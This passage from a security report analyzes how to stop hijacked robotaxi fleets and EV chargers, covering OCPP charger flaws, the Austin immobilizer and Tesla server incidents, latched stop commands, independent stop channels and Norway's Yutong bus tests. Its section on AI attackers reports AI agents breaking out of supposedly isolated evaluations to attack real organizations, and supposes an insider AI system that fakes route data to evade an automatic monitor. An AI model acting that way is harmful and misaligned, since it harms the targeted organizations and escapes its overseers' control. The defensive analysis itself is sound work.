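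Sayed and Sarieddine recommend that the charger and server prove their identities to each other with digital certificates, and that the server close duplicate connections. The protocol already provided for stronger security, but the Open Charge Alliance's *OCPP Security Operations Guide* (2026) concedes that requirements in the specification alone had "proven not to be sufficient" to make vendors build secure systems. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires operators of charging points to manage cybersecurity risks but leaves the choice of measures relatively open.

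The problem may extend beyond these 12 companies. In July, CISA (2026) published an advisory on the server behind Le Circuit Électrique, the charging network of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. Until a company has fixed and tested its authentication, defenders should treat an "off" signal from its chargers as probably accurate, not certain.

### Attacks on the chargers themselves

In other cases, hackers gained access to the chargers themselves, not just to the communication between charger and server. In March 2022, according to Sayed and Sarieddine, hackers used a backdoor, a hidden means of access, to disable Russian chargers. The screens displayed messages supporting Ukraine and attacking Russia. The researchers don't say how many chargers were affected or how long the outage lasted.

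This small incident resembles the defense that a charging company might attempt, except that attackers switched off the chargers. Russian drivers couldn't use them, and the chargers' owners had no say in when this happened. The incident also shows why the origin of the equipment matters, since anyone who knows of a backdoor may be able to disable chargers without the operator's login or cooperation.

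In February 2023, someone testing security gained remote control of an Electrify America charger through a remote-access program. In 2024, a British recall covered thousands of Wallbox chargers because of fears that attackers could use them against the national grid. The first case was a demonstration on one charger and the second was a precaution, so neither was an attack on a network.

Scientific American's *Hackers Could Use Electric Vehicle Chargers to Attack the Power Grid* describes an 18-month study by the British company Pen Test Partners, which found critical flaws in five of seven popular home and public charger models. Many of the devices let intruders start or stop charging at will. The testers could also replace one model's internal software.

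Replacing that software would be especially useful to a hijacker, because an altered charger could ignore a command to become unavailable while reporting that it was out of service. Opening the main breaker would still cut its power. Defenders who plan to stop a fleet from charging should therefore find out in advance where the breakers are and who holds the keys.

### Ambulances and evacuations

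A general charger shutdown would stop electric ambulances from charging as well as hijacked robotaxis. Emergency services often have their own charging points, which defenders could leave on. But police cars on long shifts, visiting nurses and volunteer responders may depend on public chargers.

OCPP 1.6 has an optional reservation command that could keep some chargers available to emergency services during a shutdown. The server can reserve a connector for one identifier or for a group that shares a parent identifier. The charger then refuses everyone else until the reservation ends. A company could reserve two fast chargers at each large site this way and mark the rest unavailable. It would have to issue charging cards to the emergency services beforehand and renew each reservation after use, because a reservation ends when the vehicle starts charging. It would also have to end any session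 in progress on those chargers, since a charger can't reserve an occupied connector.

Evacuations are harder to protect. Based on the highway figures above, and assuming charge is spread evenly between 20% and 90%, about 16% of electric cars couldn't complete a 100 km trip without charging, and 61% couldn't complete a 200 km trip. A charger shutdown during a wildfire or flood would leave many people stranded on the road out, even if they thought they had plenty of charge when they left.

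After two hours at highway speed, a shutdown would have stopped 61% of the hijacked vehicles and the same share of evacuees' electric cars making a similar journey. If a region is already evacuating, defenders should probably restrict the shutdown to the fleet's own depots and accept that some hijacked vehicles may charge elsewhere.

### Effects on the power grid

Generators have to match their output to demand from moment to moment. If thousands of chargers switch off together, demand drops and the grid's frequency rises until operators or automatic controls reduce generation. Ten thousand cars charging at 11 kW draw 110 megawatts (MW). At 50 kW each, they draw 500 MW, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

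An EU cybersecurity code for electricity already requires a charging company to take additional measures if an attack on its chargers could disrupt power across borders. The Open Charge Alliance reports that the lowest provisional threshold, which applies in some member states, is 250 MW of total charging capacity. A network with 5,000 chargers of 50 kW each would reach it, although they would rarely all be in use at once.

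Sayed and Sarieddine simulated attacks through chargers on a standard 39-node model of the New England grid. They found that manipulating demand at peak times could raise costs, unbalance voltages and cause line outages. The greater danger came from repeatedly switching chargers on and off in a pattern that made the grid oscillate. Sustained oscillation can damage generators even if the grid stays within its normal limits.

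These simulations model a deliberate attack, so they don't show that a single orderly shutdown would do similar damage. But they suggest that defenders should avoid repeatedly switching chargers off while an attacker switches them back on. If the attacker also has access to the charging company's server, cutting power at the site would be safer than resending the shutdown command.

Defenders can reduce the risk further by switching off the chargers in stages. A 500 MW drop spread over ten minutes is 50 MW a minute, which gives grid operators time to respond. The delay would make little difference because, on the assumptions above, it would take at least two and a half hours for any vehicle in the city to stop. Defenders should start with any site where hijacked vehicles are plugged in.

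Restoring service needs similar care. If the company paused charging by setting a power limit, every connected car could start drawing power as soon as the company lifted it. If it ended the sessions instead, customers would have to start new ones, which would spread the demand over a longer period. The company could also bring back a few hundred chargers at a time, starting with those near hospitals and along evacuation routes.

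## Whether a stop command works when the attacker holds the same channel

Emptying a fleet's batteries takes hours, so defenders facing a fast attack would rather send a stop command. But the hijacker has probably come in through the channel that carries such commands. This suggests an argument that stop commands are useless against a hijacked fleet:

1. The defenders' stop command travels over the same command channel as the hijacker's orders.
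2. Whoever holds that channel can block a stop command, reverse it or forge one.
3. The defenders can't regain the channel before the harm is done.
4. A stop command therefore fails when defenders need it most.

The argument doesn't apply to ordinary theft. A thief who drives off in a Chevrolet controls the car but not GM's server, so OnStar can still slow the car. In a fleet hijack, each of the argument's premises is true in some cases and false in others.

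### How much of the channel attacker and defender share

In February 2010, over 100 people in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or kept honking. They had bought them from Texas Auto Center, a dealership that used starter-interrupt boxes. Staff sent commands through a website, and a pager network relayed them to the boxes under the dashboards, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack*.

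Police charged a former employee, who allegedly got in with a colleague's password after the dealership laid him off and closed his account. According to a Wired account quoted by Schneier (2010) in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, the intruder first looked up particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the device and began working through it alphabetically. Carlton (2010), in the Associated Press report *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, gives a figure of more than 100 cars, while iTnews' *Employee’s online attack immobilises almost 100 cars* cites a local station's count of over 80.

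The intruder and the dealership used the same website, pager network and boxes, but PayTeck, the company behind the system, had more access than either and could change everyone's password. It did so, then gave the dealership steps for reversing all of the intruder's commands, according to F&I and Showroom's *PayTeck’s System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* (2010). This is PayTeck's own account, but The Register also reports that the password reset solved the problem. The dealership could therefore undo the damage through the same channel the intruder had used.

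Sharing a channel with the attacker is a minor problem for defenders as long as someone on their side has more access than the attacker, which is normally the case in a stolen-login hijack. In a server hijack, the intruders may have as much access to the server as anyone. If so, the defenders need help from a company further along the path, as Fiat Chrysler got from Sprint in the Jeep case.

In an on-board hijack, the defenders may control the account, the server and the network, but the unit that receives their stop command runs the attacker's software. In an insider hijack by the company, outside defenders have no access to the channel.

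### What an attacker can do with the channel

Blocking, reversing and forging commands require different levels of access. Someone with a stolen login can forge any command the account allows, and can reverse a stop if the account can release vehicles, but usually can't block an administrator's command. An intruder who controls the server can delete the command before it is sent, send the opposite command a moment later, or make the dispatcher's screen show a moving car as stopped. Compromised software in the vehicle can ignore the command and send back a false confirmation, much as an impostor could on the charging platforms CISA warned about.

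An attacker who gets into the command channel can use only the functions a vehicle already has. In March 2017, Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas, combined several small flaws to get into Mothership, the server through which Tesla exchanges all remote commands and diagnostic data with its cars. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* recounts that he could look up any car in the fleet, find its location and send it commands. He emailed Tesla's head of software security, Aaron Sigel, who called him within minutes. During the call, Hughes asked for the identification number of the Tesla nearest to Sigel. From his home in North Carolina, he then moved that car, which was in California.

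The command he used, Summon, moves an empty car forward or backward by a few dozen feet, mainly so that owners can get it out of a tight space. He could not have driven the car across town, because it had no function for longer driverless trips and access to the server didn't add one. A few months later, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that someone who hacked every autonomous Tesla could send them all to Rhode Island as a prank. That was impossible with the cars of 2017, though today's robotaxis go where their server sends them.

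It is also unclear whether Hughes could have blocked Tesla's own commands. Electrek credits him with complete control of Mothership, but Tesla's engineers could still get in to repair it that night. A hostile intruder might have tried to lock them out first.

Lars Moravy testified to the Senate in 2026 that nobody had ever taken control of a Tesla, but Hughes had, if moving a car out of a parking space counts as control. Moravy made the claim in reply to a question, and his written statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), doesn't discuss cybersecurity. Even if he meant only control of a car on the road, his claim doesn't account for the work of Keen Security Lab, whose researchers hacked a Tesla's brakes in 2016 and carried out another attack in 2017, after Tesla had begun checking digital signatures on its software. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reports that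 they could remotely send any message over the car's internal network and control its electronic control units (ECUs).

*(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) describes a flaw, fixed by Tesla in 2024, that let someone near a Model 3 send arbitrary messages on its CAN bus. Researchers found and reported the flaw, and Electrek knows of no malicious takeover of a Tesla.

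He also testified that "two people must sign off with individual keys" before new software can go to a car (Tesla North, *Tesla to Senate*, 2026). If the cars themselves check for both signatures, an intruder who controls the server would also have to steal two keys to install altered software, which would make it much harder to turn a server hijack into an on-board hijack. The rule would not have stopped Hughes from moving the car, because he only had to trigger Summon, a function Tesla had already built in.

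Limits inside a vehicle can restrict someone who misuses its built-in functions. According to TechSpot, Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff can take over a robotaxi only as a last resort, when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. These limits also bind an attacker posing as staff if the car enforces them, but if the server enforces them, an attacker who controls the server can remove them.

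### How long defenders need to regain the channel

Suppose the defenders take time D to notice the hijack and a further time R to regain the channel, and the harm occurs at time H after the hijack begins. Regaining the channel prevents the harm only if D + R is less than H by at least the time the vehicles need to stop.

In Austin, D was much longer than R. Cluley reports in *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars* that the trouble lasted five days. Customers called to complain, but Carlton reports that the dealership thought the cars had mechanical problems. Since mid-February, staff had also noticed strange changes in their records, including one that listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle. They then found that someone had ordered $130,000 worth of parts and equipment from the company that makes the devices. PayTeck says it responded as soon as the dealership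 called for help, so R may have been only hours.

The dealership was lucky that the intruder was slow and disabled only about a tenth of the 1,100 cars on the list. A script sending ten commands a second would have reached all of them in under two minutes.

Tesla's D in 2017 was almost zero, but only because Hughes told the company what he had done. Nothing in Electrek's report suggests that Tesla had noticed him on the server before his email. Tesla worked overnight and fixed the main flaw within a few hours, and the rest of the chain within a few days. That was a fast repair, but a hostile intruder would not have reported the intrusion and could have used those hours to send commands.

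Regaining control can also take years if nobody can replace a stolen key remotely. In 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego published a study of KARR and SWDS anti-theft devices, which dealers, mostly in Southern California, had installed since 2017. The devices communicate with a phone app over Bluetooth and can lock and unlock a car, sound its horn and, if it isn't already running, prevent it from starting. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* says every device used the same secret key, so anyone who discovered it could control them all. The researchers identified at least 1.4 million affected cars and later raised their estimate to at least 2.2 million.

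The researchers told the manufacturer about the flaw on January 21, 2025. The manufacturer took some early steps to reduce the risk but didn't release new software for all affected cars until July 20, 2026, according to Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*. The update came 545 days after the report, and each owner still has to install it through the app. Many don't know they have the device, because dealers left it active even in cars whose buyers had declined to pay for it. If half the owners never install the update, at least 1.1 million cars will keep the flaw until someone takes the device out or scraps the car.

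The device's range limits the danger. An attacker has to come within about five yards of a car, so he can't remotely disable thousands across a state. The flaw was also avoidable, since Yu and colleagues found that three of the six such systems they examined were robust.

How much these delays matter depends on the kind of harm. A blocked ignition does harm gradually, as the owner misses work or school each day, so regaining the channel is worthwhile even after five days. A car that drives into a crowd does most of its harm at once. For the robotaxis in the earlier example, which a hijacker sent to a bridge three miles away, H is nine minutes. Tesla needed hours to fix the main flaw even with the intruder's help. Defenders therefore can't count on regaining the channel in time if an attacker uses driverless vehicles as weapons, and would need a defense that works while the attacker still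 has access.

### Each defense against each kind of hijack

The table below rates four defenses. A "stop command" is one that defenders send over the normal channel to slow a vehicle, block its ignition or order a driverless car to pull over.

| Defense | Stolen-login hijack | Server hijack | On-board hijack | Insider hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Works, because the owner can close the account and the attacker then can't reverse the command | Unreliable, because the intruders can delete or reverse it | Unreliable, because the hostile software can ignore it and report success | Fails if the company is hostile and won't send it; may work if managers can revoke one employee's or AI system's access |
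| Expiring permissions | Work, because the owner stops renewing them for the affected vehicles | Work only once the server is offline, because the intruders renew them until then | Work only if a component that the software can't alter checks the expiry time | Work only once someone else cuts off the server, because the insider keeps renewing them |
| Cutting service | Works, but closing the account is just as effective and disrupts less | Works against live orders, because the intruders rarely control the carrier; cars may still finish trips | Mostly fails, because the software already has its instructions | Works against live orders if the carrier or cloud provider acts against its own customer |
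| Shutting down chargers | Rarely worthwhile, because the owner can close the account long before the batteries are empty | Works within hours or a day on electric vehicles, because the intruders can't close a breaker that staff have opened | Works just as slowly, because no software can run a motor without electricity | Works if the insider doesn't control the depots; otherwise the utility or police must cut the power |

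In an emergency, the defenders may not know what kind of access the attacker has. Closing the suspicious account is a quick test. If the strange orders stop, the attacker probably had only a stolen login. If they continue, the attacker controls another account, the server or the vehicles themselves, and the defenders should ask the carriers to cut service. If the vehicles keep attacking after that, they are either finishing trips they had already received or running hostile software.

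The attack can also move from one column to another, as in the Kaspersky audit, so a measure that would have worked in the first hour may no longer work by the third.

### Why a vehicle has to stay stopped

If a driverless car always obeys the latest order it receives, a hijacker with the same access as the defenders can defeat their stop command by sending orders more often. For example, if the defenders send one stop command a second and the hijacker sends nine orders a second to drive, the latest order will be to drive about 90% of the time, and the car will hardly slow down.

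Engineers could instead build the car to latch on the first valid stop command, so that it stays stopped and ignores later orders to drive until someone releases it. The emergency-stop button on a factory machine works this way. The defenders then need only one command to get through. If each attempt has a chance p of reaching the car, the chance that at least one of n attempts does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance and 44 give 99%. At one attempt a second, a command would probably get through even a badly disrupted channel within a minute.

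The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the hijacker can delete every stop command on the server, p is zero and no number of attempts will help.

The release must also require something the hijacker doesn't have. If the server can release the car, so can an intruder who controls the server. A technician could release each car by hand, or the company could require two people to approve the release with separate keys kept off the server, as Tesla reportedly does for new software. Restarting a car would then take longer than stopping it, which is preferable in a hijack. An attacker who can replace the car's software could still remove the latch, so over-the-air updates shouldn't be able to change the component that holds it.

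A latch also helps an intruder who only wants to cause disruption. The intruder could send every car in the fleet a single forged stop command, and the company would have to release each one by hand. At 15 minutes per car, including travel, releasing 10,000 cars would take 2,500 hours of work, or 25 hours for a team of 100 technicians. In Austin, the dealership could release the disabled cars remotely because PayTeck's boxes didn't latch. If they had, someone would have had to visit more than 100 homes and workplaces.

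Whether a latch is worthwhile therefore depends on what a hijacker could otherwise do with the vehicle. A hijacker usually can't drive an ordinary car remotely, so a latch on its ignition block adds little protection and makes vandalism worse. He may be able to control a driverless car while it is moving, and preventing that seems worth a day of recovery work. A company could reduce that work by having the latch release itself after 24 hours. That would be long enough for a repair like Tesla's to the main flaw in Mothership, but Tesla needed a few days to fix the whole chain.

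### Stopping 10,000 driverless cars

Suppose a hijacker has broken into the server of a robotaxi company with 10,000 cars on the road. He and the company's staff can both send commands through it. The mobile carriers can suspend the fleet's SIM cards, but that would cut off the staff as well as the hijacker. The staff would therefore have to send any stop commands before the carriers cut service, which leaves the hijacker connected in the meantime.

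The better order depends on what the cars do when they lose contact. In this example, the hijacker has sent the cars to destinations an average of ten minutes away, and a car takes one minute to pull over. The staff can send 100 commands a second, so they need 100 seconds to reach the whole fleet, and the average car gets its command after 50. The stop commands latch, and 90% of the cars have a signal. The table shows the cars' total driving time, counted from the moment the carriers are ready to cut service.

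| Order of measures | Cars that pull over when they lose contact | Cars that finish their trips when they lose contact |
|---|---|---|
| Cut service at once | 170 vehicle-hours | 1,670 vehicle-hours |
| Send stop commands for 100 seconds, then cut service | 290 vehicle-hours | 440 vehicle-hours |

If the cars pull over when they lose contact, the carriers should cut service immediately. The cut acts as a stop command that reaches every car at once and that the hijacker can't reverse. Cutting service first would suit a design like Nuro's. If the cars would finish their trips, sending the stop commands before the cut reduces the driving time by almost three-quarters. The 1,000 cars with no signal account for more than a third of the remaining driving time, because the stop commands don't reach them. A company and any regulator who might order the cut therefore need to know how the cars behave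 without a connection before they make an emergency plan.

The 100-second delay gives the hijacker enough time to send a new destination to every car the staff haven't yet stopped, or to start loading altered software. The staff shouldn't extend the delay to wait for the cars to confirm that they have stopped, since the hijacker can forge the confirmations. The carriers should cut service as soon as the last stop command has gone out.

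If the stop commands don't latch, the hijacker can undo them during the delay. If he sends orders at the same rate as the staff, about half of the 9,000 cars with a signal will have an order to drive as their latest instruction when the carriers cut the connection. The staff could leave him less time by sending stop commands to 1,000 cars in ten seconds, having the carriers suspend those SIM cards, and then moving on to the next batch. He would have seconds to reverse each stop, instead of up to 100 seconds. The carriers would need to have a list of the SIM cards in each batch and to have practiced suspending them quickly.

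The carriers also won't be ready the moment the company notices the hijack, and may need, say, five minutes. If stops are latched, staff should start sending stop commands immediately, because the hijacker can't undo them and each stopped car is one fewer for the police to deal with. Without a latch, early stop commands would achieve little and would show the hijacker that he had been noticed, so it might be better to wait until the carriers are ready.

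For a fleet with latched stops whose cars finish their trips, it would therefore be sensible to phone the carriers first, then close suspicious accounts and block software updates, and then send the stop commands. The carriers would cut service once the company had sent the command to every car. Depot workers would leave returning cars unplugged in case some have hostile software, and police would look for cars that were still moving. The company should coordinate all of this by phone, because the hijacker may be able to read messages on the company's systems.

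Restoring service is the last step and the easiest to get wrong. If the carriers reconnect the cars while the hijacker still controls the server, he can resume his attack on every car that isn't latched. The company first has to regain control of the server or connect the cars to a clean one.

### If the attacker is an AI system

An AI attacker would think and type faster than the people trying to stop it, but much of a vehicle attack happens at a speed the attacker can't change. The robotaxis sent to the bridge would still need nine minutes to get there. An AI system would also gain little speed in sending commands, because a human hijacker can already send 100 a second with a simple script.

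A human hijacker might take several minutes to notice that cars were stopping and work out why. An AI system that watched the server continuously could reverse each stop within a second, all night, for every car at once. Human staff would then have no hope of winning a contest over who sends the latest order. This makes a latch more important, because the attacker's speed matters less once a car no longer obeys the attacker's orders.

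An AI attacker could also look for a new way in while defenders were still closing the old one. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours but needed a few days to fix the others in the chain. Hughes did not want to exploit that gap, but a fast and patient attacker might use those days to search for other routes through the remaining flaws, possibly at several companies at once. R would then grow, because defenders might have to regain the channel more than once.

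AI agents have recently broken into real organizations, though none of the incidents described here involved vehicles. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, according to an investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same month, the attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

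A week is a long time to take to identify an attacker, and even a company with unusual expertise and access to the agents' records needed that long. A fleet operator could stop its cars without knowing who was attacking, but it would need to know that something was wrong. People in Austin took days to realize this, and the attacker there was one man who had a grudge and worked from a list. Shortening D probably matters more against a fast attacker than sending commands faster.

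The company could have a computer detect an attack and stop the fleet automatically, for example if more than a set share of cars left their planned routes in the same minute. This would save the time people spend debating whether the problem is real. But a system that checks every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in a million gave a false alarm, the fleet would stop for no reason about once every two years. An attacker who understood the rule could also trigger a stop by diverting enough cars.

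The automatic check would also have to run somewhere the attacker couldn't reach. If it ran on the hijacked server, an intruder could switch it off first. In an insider hijack, the AI system that routes the cars might also supply the planned routes used for comparison, so every car would appear to be where it should be.

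## Stop mechanisms that do not use the attacker's channel

Before any attack, defenders could prepare a second way to stop a vehicle, so that they don't have to fight a hijacker for control of the server. This channel is independent only if it is separate from the attacker's at every step between the person who decides to stop the vehicle and the motor that drives it.

### What has to be separate

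The table shows what this means for a robotaxi company that adds a second stop system to its cars.

| Level | What the second system needs | A shared part that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Its own logins or keys | Staff sign in to both systems with the same company password |
| Server | Its own computer and administrators, or no server at all | Both servers run under one cloud account, and an intruder who takes over the account can delete both |
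| Network | A different carrier or its own radio link | Two SIM cards from different brands use the same masts |
| Receiving unit | A separate receiver that the normal update system can't change | The receiver passes its messages through the telematics unit, which can discard them |
| Power control | A direct connection to the circuit that lets the motor turn the wheels | The receiver asks the driving computer to stop, and hostile software there ignores the request |

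A single shared part can cancel most of the benefit of a second stop channel. Suppose a company has two channels and an attacker has a 10% chance of disabling each. If the channels are fully separate, the attacker has a 1% chance of disabling both. If both depend on one login service, and the attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over and so disabling both, the chance of losing both rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 6%. Halving the attacker's chance of disabling one of the channels would only reduce this to about 5.5%.

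The boxes in Austin received commands over a pager network separate from the internet, but this separation didn't stop the intruder, who had logged in to the website that sent the pager messages.

Defenders also need information that does not come from the hijacked server. If the server's map shows every car on its normal route, nobody will use the second channel. Calls from passengers or the police would be harder to fake than the map.

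### Two buses in a Norwegian mine

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county, took two of its electric buses into a mine in Sandvika to test them for digital weaknesses. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Specialists from the telecom company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway helped with the test, which Ruter called Lion Cage, according to Bus-News.

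Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop a bus or put it out of service. Ruter told the Associated Press that Yutong could not drive the bus remotely (Fortune, 2025). The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so it had no comparable route for remote access.

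The specialists also found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong. The provider has since fixed the flaws, but they suggest that outsiders, and not only Yutong, might have been able to misuse the update system.

Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access, according to ScandAsia. Denmark's civil protection agency also knew of no case in which someone had deactivated an electric bus, according to a paper by Copenhagen's city government.

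Yutong said remote control of its buses was technically impossible because the telematics unit has no physical link to steering, propulsion or brakes, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*. The company added that updates require the operator's approval and change only comfort functions, screens and diagnostic software.

This doesn't fully answer Ruter, which described access to the battery and power supply, without which an electric bus can't move. Ruter never claimed that Yutong could steer or brake a bus. The two companies could settle the matter by sending a harmless command to the power controls of a parked bus while both watched, but neither seems to have published such a test. The operator's approval is a useful safeguard against a careless update, but if Yutong's server enforces it, an intruder or insider who controls that server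 could bypass it.

*Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, criticizes Ruter for comparing a connected bus with an old one that had no online functions, and for not involving Yutong. The criticism of the comparison is fair. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that new Mercedes buses also take over-the-air updates, so a modern European bus might have produced similar results, though this doesn't make the Yutong bus any safer.

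Ruter first reported that the buses' cameras had no internet connection. According to its later *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026), the cameras do send images over the internet, but only to the bus operators.

### Cutting off the manufacturer

The bus's simple design made it easy to protect because all outside signals reach its critical systems by a single route. Ruter can isolate the bus by removing the SIM card, or it can filter the signals. By June 2026, Ruter had introduced ways to monitor and delay incoming signals and was still developing firewalls under its own control. It also planned to test more vehicles that year. Its chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, expects firewalls to be harder to add to the next generation of buses, whose systems will be more closely connected.

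A delay gives Ruter's staff time to examine an update before it reaches the bus. They would at least notice an unannounced update. But urgent security fixes would also have to wait, unless staff could approve them quickly.

Removing SIM cards takes longer than sending a command. The newspaper Aftenposten reports that Ruter has about 300 Yutong buses, while the Associated Press says more than 100. If removing the card took five minutes per bus, ten technicians would need two and a half hours for 300 buses, assuming every bus was at a depot.

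Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, says in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) that unplugging the card doesn't affect how the bus drives. Some Finnish operators have already disconnected their Yutong buses, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*, but a Helsinki transport official warned that operators who do this lose remote diagnostics and may have trouble with warranty repairs.

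None of these measures stops a bus, but Ruter doesn't need them to, because every bus has a driver who can brake. Ruter's concern is that someone else might stop its buses, perhaps when the city needs them for an evacuation. A robotaxi company also has to worry that a driverless car may keep driving after the company cuts it off from a hijacker.

### What other authorities did in 2026

Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had 469 Chinese-built electric buses when the Norwegian results came out, 262 of them from Yutong. It hired the consulting firm EY to assess the risk. EY found real but manageable risks and no reason to consider Chinese buses less secure than others, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). EY recommended stricter contracts that include a way to restrict or disconnect functions, for example by removing the SIM card.

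EY's finding can't settle the dispute between Ruter and Yutong. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not run technical tests on the buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026).

In Britain, Baroness Pidgeon asked in the House of Lords in January 2026 whether the government would require firewalls when transport companies buy electric buses. The minister replied that officials were still looking into the reports from Norway (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In May, the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, wrote to a parliamentary committee that England had just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of its buses. They receive software updates in a workshop rather than remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026).

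This removes the most powerful kind of remote access, but the buses still have a data connection, which Pelican advises worried operators to cut by unplugging the SIM card. Whether that connection is safe depends on which of the bus's systems the telematics unit can reach.

Singapore and Canberra also update their buses on site. Singapore's Ministry of Transport says that staff install updates over a wired connection at the depot after the transport authority has verified them. Manufacturers assured the authority that they couldn't send remote commands, and the authority planned independent tests to check this. The ACT Government's *Sovereign control of Yutong buses* (2025) says that nobody has ever enabled over-the-air updates on Canberra's Yutong buses.

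In its consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) considers all modern buses potentially vulnerable, whatever their origin and whether or not they are electric. It judges a direct cyberattack by Chinese actors on their own vehicle brands unlikely but doesn't rule out digital attacks on Norwegian buses. The ministry doesn't yet know enough to judge technical protections such as firewalls, but whatever it learns about them, it wants to encourage counties to buy buses from several manufacturers and countries. Norway's road authority estimates that without such measures, about 60% of buses could by 2033 come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation.

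A fleet with several brands of vehicle is partly protected, because an attacker who takes over one manufacturer's server can't automatically reach the other brands. This protection would be weaker if several brands used the same update platform. Avoiding a particular supplier can also be expensive. Movia estimated in 2025 that choosing European over Chinese electric buses in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

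### Switches inside the vehicle

At a governors' meeting in 2017, Elon Musk imagined hackers sending every Tesla to Rhode Island. As a safeguard, he proposed a button in the car that no software could override, which would give the occupants control and cut the link to the servers. In 2019 Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, called for a switch that disconnects a car from the internet.

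A switch that takes a car offline has to cut the modem's power or disconnect its antenna. A touchscreen button relies on the car's software to disconnect, and hostile software could display an "offline" symbol while staying connected. If the car has a second modem, the switch has to disconnect that too.

A car disconnected from its network can still carry out commands it has already received. To stop it, someone would need a switch that prevents the motor from driving the wheels but leaves the steering and brakes powered. Factory machines often have a hard-wired circuit that disables the motor while leaving other systems powered.

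Even then, a car traveling at 50 km/h on a level road can roll for about half a kilometer or more if nobody brakes, so an empty robotaxi would also need a brake that works without the driving computer. Trucks and buses have spring-loaded parking brakes that air pressure holds open, and an emergency system could apply them by gradually releasing the air. But UN Regulation No. 162 forbids an immobilizer to apply the brakes, so regulators in countries that follow the regulation would have to approve such a system under different rules.

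A passenger can press a stop switch within seconds, without a signal or a login. But an empty vehicle has nobody to press it, and empty vehicles are the ones a hijacker could most easily use as weapons.

### A receiver that accepts only "stop"

A company could give each driverless car a small radio receiver that can only stop the car. An attacker who gained control of this system could halt cars but not start them or choose their destinations. One broadcast would reach every receiver in range at once, whereas a server has to send each car its own command.

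The receiver would have to reject forged messages. It could hold a public key, which can verify a digital signature but can't create one. An attacker who took one receiver apart would then learn nothing that could stop other cars. The KARR and SWDS anti-theft devices lacked this protection because they all used the same secret key.

An attacker could also record a genuine stop message and broadcast it again the next day. To prevent this, each message needs a serial number and an expiry time, and the receiver needs a clock that the car's other computers can't change.

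Nobody should be able to alter the receiver's software remotely, since an attacker could use the same route. Fixing a serious flaw would then require a workshop visit for every car. A stolen key would be easier to deal with if the company built each receiver with a second public key. A message signed with the matching private key would make the receiver stop accepting messages signed with the stolen key.

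Jamming remains possible, but a remote hijacker would have trouble jamming 10,000 cars spread across a city. The company could program the receivers to stop the cars whenever the signal disappeared, but this would cause false stops, as expiring permissions do. A simple receiver also can't send a confirmation, so someone would have to check from the street or the air whether the cars had stopped.

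### Several signatures and keys kept offline

If one employee can order a stop, one stolen key is enough to forge the order. Requiring several people to sign it reduces this risk but makes it more likely that a signer is unavailable in an emergency. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that an attacker steals any given key and an assumed 10% chance that defenders cannot reach any given key holder, with all of these events independent.

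| Signatures required | Attacker can forge a stop | Defenders can't send one |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two keys | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three keys | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring any two of three keys is better in both respects than relying on one. The advantage depends on keeping the keys apart, because three keys stored on laptops on the same office network are little better than one.

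Different organizations, such as the robotaxi company, the police and a transport regulator, should hold the stop mechanisms. If the company were the hijacker, the police and the regulator could stop its cars without its consent.

An offline key sits on a device that never connects to a network, so nobody can steal it remotely. But getting the device out of a safe could take longer than the nine minutes the hijacked robotaxis needed to reach the bridge. The key holders could instead sign a stop message for each city district in advance, make each one valid for a week, and give them to the people who run the radio transmitter, who could send one in seconds. A thief who obtained one could stop that district's cars, but could not change the message to cover another district.

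Uptane, an open framework for securing vehicle software updates, uses offline keys in a similar way. An online server chooses the updates for each vehicle, while a separate repository holds a list of approved software, signed with keys that the manufacturer can keep offline. The vehicle installs an update only if the server's choice matches the list. An intruder who controls only the online server can withhold updates or choose an unsuitable one from the list, but can't make the vehicle accept newly written malware.

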